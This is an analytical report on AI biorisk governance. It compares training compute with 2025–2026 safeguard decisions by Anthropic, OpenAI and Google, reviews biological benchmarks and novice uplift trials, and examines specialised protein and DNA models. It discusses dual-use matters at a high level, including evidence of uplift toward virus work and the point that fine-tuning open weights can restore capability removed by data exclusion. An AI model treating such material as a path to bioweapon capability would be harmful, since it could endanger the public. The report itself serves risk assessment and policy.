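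OpenAI wrote that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High. It didn't claim a sudden jump in capability, and this evidence doesn't show one. Each recent improvement might look minor on its own, but together such steps could take a model over the threshold. Suppose the threshold θ is 27.0 and the sum of log C, algorithmic progress, post-training and elicitation is 26.7, 26.8, 26.9 and 27.0 for four successive models. Each step may be too small for the tests to detect, so a developer that compares each model only with the previous one could cross the threshold without noticing. OpenAI applied the safeguards at some point in its own sequence of models without claiming to know exactly where the threshold was.

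OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for ChatGPT agent or o3, but Epoch AI lists o3 among models trained with less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's training compute. If ChatGPT agent started from the same pre-trained model as o3, the two would differ only in post-training and tools. OpenAI would then have flagged ChatGPT agent but not o3 at nearly the same log C, because of differences in p and e. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent beat o3 mainly where searching helped, which fits this reading, but OpenAI hasn't said how the two models' pre-training compares.

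### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's framework sets two thresholds for each danger. At the critical capability level, a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protection. The alert threshold comes earlier and indicates that a model may be approaching that level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August, reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches the full level if it can significantly assist "a low-resourced actor" in a way that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties, compared with using no generative AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the full level and needed more study to determine whether it had.

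Google published less numerical evidence for its decision than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Deep Think outscored every earlier Gemini model on public multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry, including an earlier version of SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind considers the knowledge in such tests necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Domain experts often found more detail in Deep Think's answers to open-ended questions than in earlier models' answers, but the model did not consistently get through all the key bottleneck steps.

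Google gives expert red-teaming, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save the attacker. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. In interim results, outside testers found improved planning along with errors that only an expert would notice.

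Google added filters, usage monitoring and enforcement against accounts. It didn't need to strengthen security for the model's weights because its existing measures met the standard for this level. Anthropic had to activate stronger protections against both weight theft and misuse. Both companies flagged a model, but the changes this required differed, which could affect how readily a company flags one.

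Deep Think's training compute is also unpublished. The model belongs to the Gemini 2.5 family, and adds new reinforcement learning and a method that explores several lines of thought in parallel before answering. Epoch AI thinks training Gemini 2.5 Pro probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP but gives no specific estimate. Running a model in parallel increases the compute used per answer but not the training compute, so training FLOP would not reflect some of the difference between Deep Think and earlier versions of 2.5 Pro. That difference was large enough that Google ran a full set of evaluations.

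### GPT-5's reasoning model

GPT-5, released on 7 August, is a set of models with a router that chooses between them. OpenAI treated the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI again says it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, and describes it as still on the cusp. It says it treated the model as High mainly to be organisationally ready for future updates, which might be more capable.

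The scores support OpenAI's caution about claiming more. On a new test of 156 troubleshooting questions, based on protocols that scientists had used themselves, gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point above o3. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score of 12 PhD scientists, 36.4 percent, as an indicative threshold for that test. o3 remained the best model on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, and ChatGPT agent remained the best on the open-ended protocol questions, where the median expert still outscored every model.

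SecureBio compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 and with xAI's Grok 4 on several of its own tests. OpenAI printed the average scores (in percent):

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 | 42.0 | Not given | 22.6 |
| Same test, text-only questions | 46.0 | 44.8 | 45.8 | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 30.8 |
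| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 32.4 |
| World Class Biology | 47.6 | 44.1 | 37.4 | Not given |

OpenAI flagged gpt-5-thinking but had not flagged o3, even though o3 scored higher on three of the five rows. On a long plasmid-design task in virology, the versions of the two models that don't refuse requests scored 0.825 and 0.830. After testing both models by hand, SecureBio called them broadly similar in capability.

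Evaluators use such "helpful-only" versions so that refusals don't hide what a model can do, but the extra training that produces them can also lower a model's scores. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9 percent and the ordinary version 53.7 percent, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and o3. On Anthropic's first virology task, the final versions of its models also outscored the helpful-only ones. A developer that reported only the helpful-only score could understate a model's ability.

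OpenAI applied the High designation to gpt-5-thinking whether or not the model runs with extra parallel compute, explaining that parallel running can raise scores on some evaluations and that the model was already near the threshold. Google had tested Deep Think directly in its parallel setting. Both developers judged a model together with the way it runs, whereas a compute cap would apply only to training.

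### Flagged and unflagged models on one scale

The next table compares the four flagged models with models that the same developers released in 2025 without the safeguards. It lists GPT-4.5 as unflagged because OpenAI described all its models before ChatGPT agent as below High.

| Model and release | Decision on biological safeguards | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | Not needed | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
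| GPT-4.5, February | Below High | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from benchmarks, about 2 × 10²⁶ from chips |
| o3, April | Below High | Above 10²⁵, probably under 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May | Not needed | 5.0 × 10²⁵, no range |
| **Claude Opus 4, May** | ASL-3, threshold not ruled out | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| **ChatGPT agent, July** | High as a precaution | No figure, same family as o3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August** | Alert reached, full level undetermined | No figure, 2.5 Pro probably above 10²⁵ |
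| **GPT-5 thinking, August** | High as a precaution | No figure, very likely below GPT-4.5 |

The training-compute ranges of the flagged and unflagged models overlap almost completely, so no cap between 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP separates the two groups. A cap of 2 × 10²⁶ would have allowed every unflagged model in the table, if GPT-4.5's central estimate is right, but it would probably have allowed all four flagged models too. A cap of 10²⁵ would have stopped the flagged models and, if the estimates are right, all the others as well.

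OpenAI flagged GPT-5 but not GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 very likely used less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques could match a given performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch inferred which model used more compute from OpenAI's circumstances and did not measure it, so some doubt remains. Better compute figures might narrow the ranges, but they probably wouldn't reverse the order. If the order is right, any compute threshold that flags GPT-5 would also flag GPT-4.5, regardless of the error in the individual estimates.

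As expected, only the larger of Anthropic's two models triggered biological-risk safeguards. The two have the same date and developer, so their a, p and e are probably close.

If the compute estimate is based on test scores instead of company decisions, it depends on the pass mark. GPT-4o, which came out a year before any of the flagged models, had already passed the average expert score on OpenAI's version of the virology troubleshooting questions. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o was trained with 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this mark implies a threshold of at most 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. None of the models that OpenAI tested up to and including GPT-5 had reached the consensus expert score of 80 percent on the tacit-knowledge test, so using that score as the mark implies a threshold higher than the compute OpenAI had used for any of them.

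### The Grok models

xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used more training compute than any of the flagged models, so they are a useful check. Epoch AI puts them at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute alone decided what a model could do, both should have been well ahead of Opus 4, whose central estimate is about a third of theirs.

SecureBio's test scores allow a comparison that doesn't depend on each company's policy, and they include Grok 4. It scored about the same as o3 on the text-only virology questions, two and a half points higher in molecular biology, and seven points lower in each of the other two tests. If o3 used under 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Grok 4 had at least eight times as much training compute but no clear advantage on these tests. Transformer reports that xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, but that assessors didn't find it markedly better in general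 use than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made, which would show up as a smaller value of a.

Epoch AI based its Grok 4 compute estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. Epoch's better-documented estimates are usually off by a factor of two or three, and an error would have to be much larger than that to erase the eightfold difference. SecureBio's tests measure knowledge and troubleshooting, and Grok 4 might do better or worse on long tasks with tools.

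### The safeguards reach smaller models

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its largest model, Claude Opus 4, had the capabilities ASL-3 guards against, but it judged that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need those protections. By September, it could no longer rule out those capabilities in its mid-sized model either, and it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. Sonnet models cost less to run than Opus models and reach more users. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest tier, followed in October under ASL-2.

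The effect on a compute estimate depends on how much compute Anthropic used to train Sonnet 4.5. If it used about as much as for Sonnet 4, roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, better algorithms and post-training explain why Sonnet 4.5 triggered the safeguards. If it used several times more, the extra compute could be most of the explanation, and Sonnet 4.5 would be about as large a training run as the earlier Opus.

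OpenAI's GPT-5 family includes gpt-5-thinking-mini, which succeeds o4-mini, and a smaller nano version. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, because they are small. If OpenAI applied the High safeguards to a mini model of similar size, the lowest training compute among models that triggered safeguards would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

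The 2026 determinations are also harder to compare with those of 2025. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training became CB-1, which covers known chemical and biological weapons but not the radiological and nuclear weapons that CBRN-3 included. A researcher who adds 2026 models to the table above would have to check whether a model that Anthropic places at CB-1 would also have failed the 2025 rule-out.

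## Do those biological evaluations measure real help to an attacker?

The thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied in 2025 all concern what a person could do with a model's help, but most of the tests behind their decisions measured what the model could do by itself. An attacker would still have to ask the model useful questions, notice wrong answers, do the laboratory work, and get equipment and materials.

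The uplift that a trial measures can depend on which step of an attack it tests. Suppose someone with only the internet has a 10 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 5 percent chance of managing the laboratory work. If the two chances are independent, the overall chance is 0.5 percent. A model that raises only the chance of correct planning, to 40 percent, raises the overall chance to 2 percent. A trial of planning would correctly measure a fourfold uplift, and a trial of laboratory work would correctly measure none. The chances may not be independent, though. If the only people able to do the laboratory work are those who could have planned the attack unaided, the model adds nothing overall.

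The compute estimate for a capability therefore depends on the measure. A regulator who used the average human score on OpenAI's virology troubleshooting questions would get a low figure, because GPT-4o had already passed that score, but one who wanted evidence that novices succeed in a laboratory would have no figure.

### Tests that models take alone

Several developers share a biological test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), through the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio designed its 322 questions to measure practical virology knowledge, mainly the troubleshooting of experiments, and left out overtly hazardous material. In the usual format, a model has to pick all the true statements from a list, and only those. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. Developers don't always use the same set of questions. *Beam Model Technical Report*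 (2026) counts 279 in the full benchmark and drops the 172 that need images. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the remaining questions. The report describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI examined the biological tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. By their count, benchmarks, or sets of questions that a computer can grade, made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They consider the VCT much more informative than the other two common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Part of LAB-Bench, which tests general biology research skills, asks models to find errors that its designers planted in published protocols, but an attacker could look up the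 correct version. Ho and Berg thought many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy read like a science quiz.

By mid-2025, models had passed the expert scores on most of the public benchmarks and were approaching full marks. Anthropic described the VCT as saturated too, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was o3's 43.8 percent and bad questions were unlikely to put half the marks out of reach. SecureBio has since measured 52.0 percent for a pre-release model, which supports their view. Anthropic needed low scores to show that a model had not reached a threshold, and the VCT no longer worked for that purpose once models outscored experts. Researchers can still use it to plot ability against training compute.

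Ho and Berg's main point is that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer the questions probably adds little risk, but one that answers them well may or may not help an amateur, because the questions leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult. OpenAI was still running its virology, protocol and tacit-knowledge questions on GPT-5.5 in 2026, many model generations after its models first beat the human average on the virology questions.

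### Trials with people at a screen

A mid-2025 Future of Life Institute comparison of seven developers lists a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. Two larger studies of novices followed in February 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people without biology training a series of problems to solve on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory. The table compares some of their results with those of Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4.

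| Task and measure | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: weapon-acquisition plan, average grade | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues: VCT questions, accuracy | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues: long virology design task, average score | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells, share who succeeded | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Hong and colleagues: core laboratory sequence, share who finished | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

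The participants in all three studies used models from roughly the same period, so differences between the models can't explain much of this spread.

Across all their tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that access to models multiplied a novice's odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5 to 17 percent. On the VCT, novices with models also beat the experts' 22.2 percent, though the comparison is a little uneven because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The long virology task was the only one where models didn't help. Everyone doing it received the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues suspect replaced the searching a model would otherwise have done. Some refusals and an error in the instructions also affected the result.

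The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent and the assisted novices 25.3 percent. A developer that tests only the model may therefore overestimate how well a beginner would do with its help.

Anthropic's trial was much smaller. Both of its averages had margins of 13 points, and if they lay at opposite ends of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. That wide range includes the limit of 2.8. Deloitte's grading rubric isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how useful a plan that scored 63 percent would have been to an attacker. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It still kept a similar limit to be conservative.

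### Trials in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested the hands-on part. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' practical experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone through tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and an equipped laboratory, but no protocols. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start, and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks.

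The main measure was whether a participant finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without. People with models did better at growing cells, and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect, but they put the chance of some benefit at about 85 percent. Using the same statistical model, they estimated that models made finishing all three tasks only 1.32 times as likely, compared with about 2.9 times if the tasks were independent and each had an uplift of 1.42. One likely reason is that people who finished one task were more likely to finish the others.

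These results are weak evidence against a moderate uplift. The organisers had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group would finish the core sequence, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results also depended on how people used the models, and two in five participants with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which beginners could not easily catch. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

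However, the trial involved less work than a real attack would. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. But a real attacker might have more time and motivation.

In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, a researcher who helped run the trial thinks its results should lower estimates of the risk. Biologists and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent of the group with models to finish the core sequence, compared with 12 percent of the other group. The researcher also warns that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together, so they may understate what a practised user could do a few months later.

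The other laboratory evidence is more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a test protein, using either an AI reasoning model or the internet alone. Hong and colleagues count it among pilots with ten or fewer participants.

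The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. That ratio is for writing protocols, so it is closer to Anthropic's measure than to Hong's. The institute also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Their success shows uplift only if novices without a model fail, and more than half of Hong's internet group managed to grow cells.

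As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with that year's models, but Anthropic ran a planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview, this time with PhD-level biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the graders judged even the best plans not fully viable. Experts may be the more important group. The seven specialists who examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most, and thought undergraduates would still need practical skills.

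Time is a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than money. METR's post puts the cost of Hong's trial at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but four people spent over a year on the trial, and developers released four frontier models while it was running. The post proposes checking benchmarks against a new trial about every six months and using the benchmarks to evaluate each model released in between.

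### Precaution without proof

Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons argue that laboratory work depends on physical skill that people learn only by practice, and that a weapon needs equipment and premises that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The developers' tests don't answer either objection. Ho and Berg give both some weight, but reply that virologists don't rank physical skill far above the other obstacles and that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests aren't strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make weapons, and that Anthropic was still largely right to activate ASL-3.

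These conclusions are compatible because a safeguard decision needs less evidence than a scientific claim. An unnecessary filter costs a company money and blocks some legitimate research questions, while a missing one could contribute to a pandemic. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. METR's post adds that filters take months to build and improve with use, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger will be late. The post accepts slow trials only for releases that a company can reverse. A developer can tighten the filters on a closed model after a bad result, but can't recall an open-weight one.

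Even with a clear trial result, the expected harm would remain uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of Hong's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

The claim that AI crossed the biological threshold in 2025 is defensible if it means that three leading developers could no longer show that their best models were below it, or that untrained people with those models outscored experts on written virology questions. The evidence doesn't show that the models enabled novices to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't, since the one large trial found no significant effect and was too small to exclude a moderate one. OpenAI's wording hasn't gone further than this, and in August 2026 the company was still "treating" GPT-5.6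 Sol and Luna as High in biology.

The compute figures have the same limit. Epoch AI's compute range for Claude Opus 4 marks the point at which Anthropic's tests could no longer clearly rule out dangerous capability. Hong's trial can't locate the threshold itself, because participants could switch between models ranging from the GPT-4 series to Opus 4 and GPT-5. Even a large uplift would have shown only that at least one of those models, or some combination of them, was enough to provide it.

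## Why can specialised biology models raise concern at far lower compute?

The four models that triggered safeguards in 2025 learned mostly from text, whereas biological design models learn from protein or genetic sequences and predict or generate biological molecules. Of those with published figures, the largest took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would affect none of them.

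### What a model learns from sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Living things use twenty main kinds, so researchers can write a protein as a string in a twenty-letter alphabet. The order of the letters largely determines how the chain folds, and the fold determines much of what the protein does. DNA, written in four letters, encodes proteins and helps control when a cell makes them.

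Training these models works much like pre-training on text. In *ESM3*, the company EvolutionaryScale hid parts of each protein's sequence, structure and function and trained its protein model to fill them in. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter of DNA.

Predicting protein sequences teaches a model biology because natural selection has already filtered the data. Suppose thousands of related proteins have the same amino acid at one position because any substitute stops the protein working. Organisms with a substitute mostly died out, so a model that predicts well has to give substitutes a low probability. If it gives the usual amino acid a probability of 0.9 and a substitute 0.01, the base-10 logarithm of 0.01/0.9 is about −2, and a researcher can take that as a sign that the change would damage the protein.

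*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, tests scores of this kind against laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Evo 2 was competitive with the best comparable protein models on bacterial and human proteins, and better than earlier models on RNA that doesn't code for protein. Nobody had labelled the genes in its training data, but it gave low probabilities to mutations in the places where biologists know they do most harm. Evo 2 is compared with other software and experiments because there isn't really a human expert score. Nobody can tell the effect of a mutation by reading a string of letters.

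### Why the compute is low

Evo 2 has a disclosed 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Brixi and colleagues report the same figure. Llama 3.1 405B used about sixteen times as much compute, mostly because it has ten times as many parameters; it trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Evo 2 can presumably be smaller because it doesn't have to learn human languages, programming and general knowledge. Its tokens are also simpler. Each is one of four letters and carries at most two bits, while a word fragment comes from a vocabulary of many thousands.

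Models built for one kind of prediction need even less compute. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that Evo 2 used about 150 times the compute of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. That would make AlphaFold's training compute about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.

The threshold θ in the relation log C + a + p + e ≥ θ depends on the training data, so a single value of θ applies only to models that learn from similar data. For predicting a protein's shape, θ is at most about 22.2 with AlphaFold's data and methods. A model trained mostly on text would need far more compute to reach the same ability, if it ever did.

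The largest biology models with published figures are these:

| Model | Developer | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Claude Opus 4's central estimate, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, 2023 | Tsinghua University and BioMap | 1 trillion protein tokens | 6.0 × 10²³ | 250 |
| ESM3, 2024 | EvolutionaryScale | 771 billion protein tokens | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Arc Institute | 9.3 trillion DNA tokens | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 67 |
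| ESMC-6B, weights released 2026 | Biohub | 2.8 billion protein sequences | 2.37 × 10²³ | 630 |

Epoch's full range for Opus 4 is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 22 to 89 times as much training compute as Evo 2 used. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used some 220 times as much as Evo 2.

The biology figures are given without ranges. They are more certain than those for closed general models, but not exact. The formula gives 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP for ESM3, less than half the published number, perhaps because training passed over some proteins more than once. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that xTrimoPGLM trained on 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, those chips would have performed 1.0 to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two to three times the published total, so either the chips were idle more than usual or the total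 is somewhat low. Even a threefold error would not bring the training compute of any of these models near that of the general ones.

ESMC-6B, the most recent of the four, took less than a quarter of ESM3's training compute. Biohub's model card, *ESMC 6B*, gives 1.3 and 2.2 × 10²² FLOP for smaller versions. EvolutionaryScale, which the non-profit Biohub has since acquired, said that the ESMC models match or exceed much larger ones of the previous generation, which would be ordinary algorithmic progress. But ESMC represents proteins for other software to use, whereas ESM3 generates them, so the two totals don't measure the compute needed for the same capability.

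### Is compute what holds biology models back?

In early 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown 8 to 10 times a year for six years, about as fast as for language models. Its later analysis, with more data, suggests slower growth. Epoch AI fitted trends to the four largest models at each date and found a break in 2021 or 2022, though the evidence for a break is not conclusive. Since then, compute has grown about 3.7 times a year for protein language models (range 2.0 to 6.0) and about 2.2 times for specialised models such as AlphaFold (1.1 to 7.4), compared with about five times for frontier general models. The two biology trends are based on only 18 and 17 models, respectively.

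If the training compute of the largest biology model grew 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's total in early 2025, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2028. The ends of the range give 2027 and 2030. The field may not keep to this trend, because the availability and quality of data seem to limit progress more than compute does. That is the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, with training totals from 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch thinks compute might matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse.

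Model developers are more optimistic about scale. EvolutionaryScale reports that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems, and the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 completed genes better than the 7-billion-parameter version. Both views can be right, because scale helps when there is enough suitable data, and the most useful kinds are scarce. There are billions of raw protein sequences, but the main public archive held only about 213,000 experimentally determined structures in early 2024 and was growing by 6.5 percent a year.

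Companies have started to use private data to get around the shortage. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, attributes its new system's large gains to proprietary data and methods. A model can improve this way without using more FLOP.

Biology models also produce better results when run for longer. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 propose many candidate stretches of DNA, scored them with other models, and kept the best at each step. The designs improved steadily as the number of candidates grew. As with general models, training compute doesn't reflect this gain.

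### The 10²³ threshold

The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth of the general figure. Developers had to describe their security measures and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, but the order didn't forbid the training.

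The order did not explain why it chose 10²³. By Epoch AI's count, xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, and more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten below it, so the threshold covered only the top of the field at the time and whatever came next. The general threshold of 10²⁶ was also set at the top of its field, since Epoch's estimates put no model above it until 2025. The thousandfold difference between the thresholds seems to reflect how much compute each kind of developer was using more than a calculation of relative danger.

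The lower threshold of 10²³ operations covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which left a gap. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, took more than 10²³ operations to train, but protein and genetic databases were a minority of its training data, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. A general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them from protein sequences, would be trained on as much protein data as xTrimoPGLM was. It would use 10²⁴ FLOP on that data, ten times the biological threshold, yet its developer would not have had to report it. Epoch estimated that such a model could be trained on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still count as a text model.

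The order's thresholds were interim, and the Commerce Department was to replace them. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from developers. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Akin, lists the triggers as training runs above 10²⁶ operations and very large computing clusters. Neither is specific to biology. The 10²³ threshold lapsed with the order in January 2025, a month before Arc Institute released Evo 2, which was trained with more than 22 times that much compute.

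All four models in the table would exceed 10²³ FLOP. AlphaFold, on the estimate above, would not.

### What laboratories have confirmed

ESM3's best-known result is a fluorescent protein, of the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. EvolutionaryScale gave the model the structure of a few amino acids at the core of a natural fluorescent protein and asked for complete proteins. Researchers made and tested 96 of the designs, and several glowed, including one that was unlike any known protein but fifty times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins. They had the model continue from that design, tested 96 more, and found one about as bright as natural versions, though only 58 percent of its sequence matched its closest known relative.

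In May 2026, Biohub reported a broader success, using ESMFold2, a structure model built on ESMC, to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88 percent of the compact designs attached, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29 percent of the designs derived from antibodies (Biohub, 2026). These are the developer's own figures, and attaching to a chosen target is much simpler than most of what a living organism does.

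The evidence for whole genomes in Brixi and colleagues' paper is weaker. Evo 2 generated DNA as long as a small bacterium's genome, and nearly 70 percent of its genes resembled known protein families, up from 18 percent with its predecessor. This was a software check for resemblance, which doesn't establish that a cell could live on the generated DNA.

### Leaving out the dangerous data

Evo 2's developers filtered its training data to remove the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. When they tested the trained model, it predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect humans. Its output was close to random when testers tried to get it to produce such proteins.

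The biology model with the highest published training compute, more than 22 times the old threshold, was roughly useless in the area that worried the people who set the threshold. A smaller model trained on the excluded data might well do better.

However, Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a specific task could undo the exclusion, and they published the weights, code and data. Epoch AI likewise argues that someone with the right data can fine-tune the missing ability back into any model whose weights are public. Data exclusion therefore gives more protection when the developer keeps the weights private, which also lets the developer filter requests. For open models, it increases the skill and effort that misuse takes, but it is hard to say by how much without trying to restore the ability, and few people would want to publish such a test in detail.

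Only 3.2 percent of the models in Epoch's 2026 database have any documented safeguard, and more than half of those are general models. About 2.5 percent have a documented risk assessment. Epoch used AI to extract most of the database from papers, but its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand. They did not assess whether the safeguards work. Many of the models without documented safeguards are probably harmless, since the database includes tools for designing small drug molecules. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* that the most capable biology models tended to have more safeguards.

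### Do these tools help beginners?

A chat model might help an untrained person follow known methods. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some biological tools pose a different danger because they could advance what science can do, making deadlier attacks possible. On this view, these tools mostly help people who are already skilled.

The laboratory results support the point about skill. ESM3's users had to know which fragment of a protein to start from, then make and measure nearly two hundred candidates. Even at Biohub's success rates, researchers have to test designs to find out which work. A beginner wouldn't know what to ask for or be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

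A general model might be able to query a specialised one. Epoch's database already has a category for agents that use biology tools. Claude Opus 4 used software to design sequences in Anthropic's 2025 virology tasks. NTI's 2026 scan cites an OpenAI report on an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 worked to make protein production cheaper and more productive. Some researchers are merging the two kinds of model. *Trion-1* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines language, protein sequence and protein structure in one system.

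General models will probably remove the software part of the barrier first, because they are already good at choosing a program, formatting its input and reading its output. The physical part is harder to remove, as the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial found. An automated laboratory would remove some of that difficulty, but only for someone who has access to one, and its owner can screen the work. There seems to be no published trial in which novices use an agent to run biological design tools and then test the results at the bench, so the claim that agents remove the skill limit is a reasonable but untested forecast. The case is stronger for skilled users, because they can already do the steps that the agent can't.

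### One number or two?

A single compute limit can't work for both specialised biology models and general models. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a biology model trained with 44 times as much compute as Evo 2, while a limit of 10²³ FLOP would forbid general models at the scale of GPT-3 or larger.

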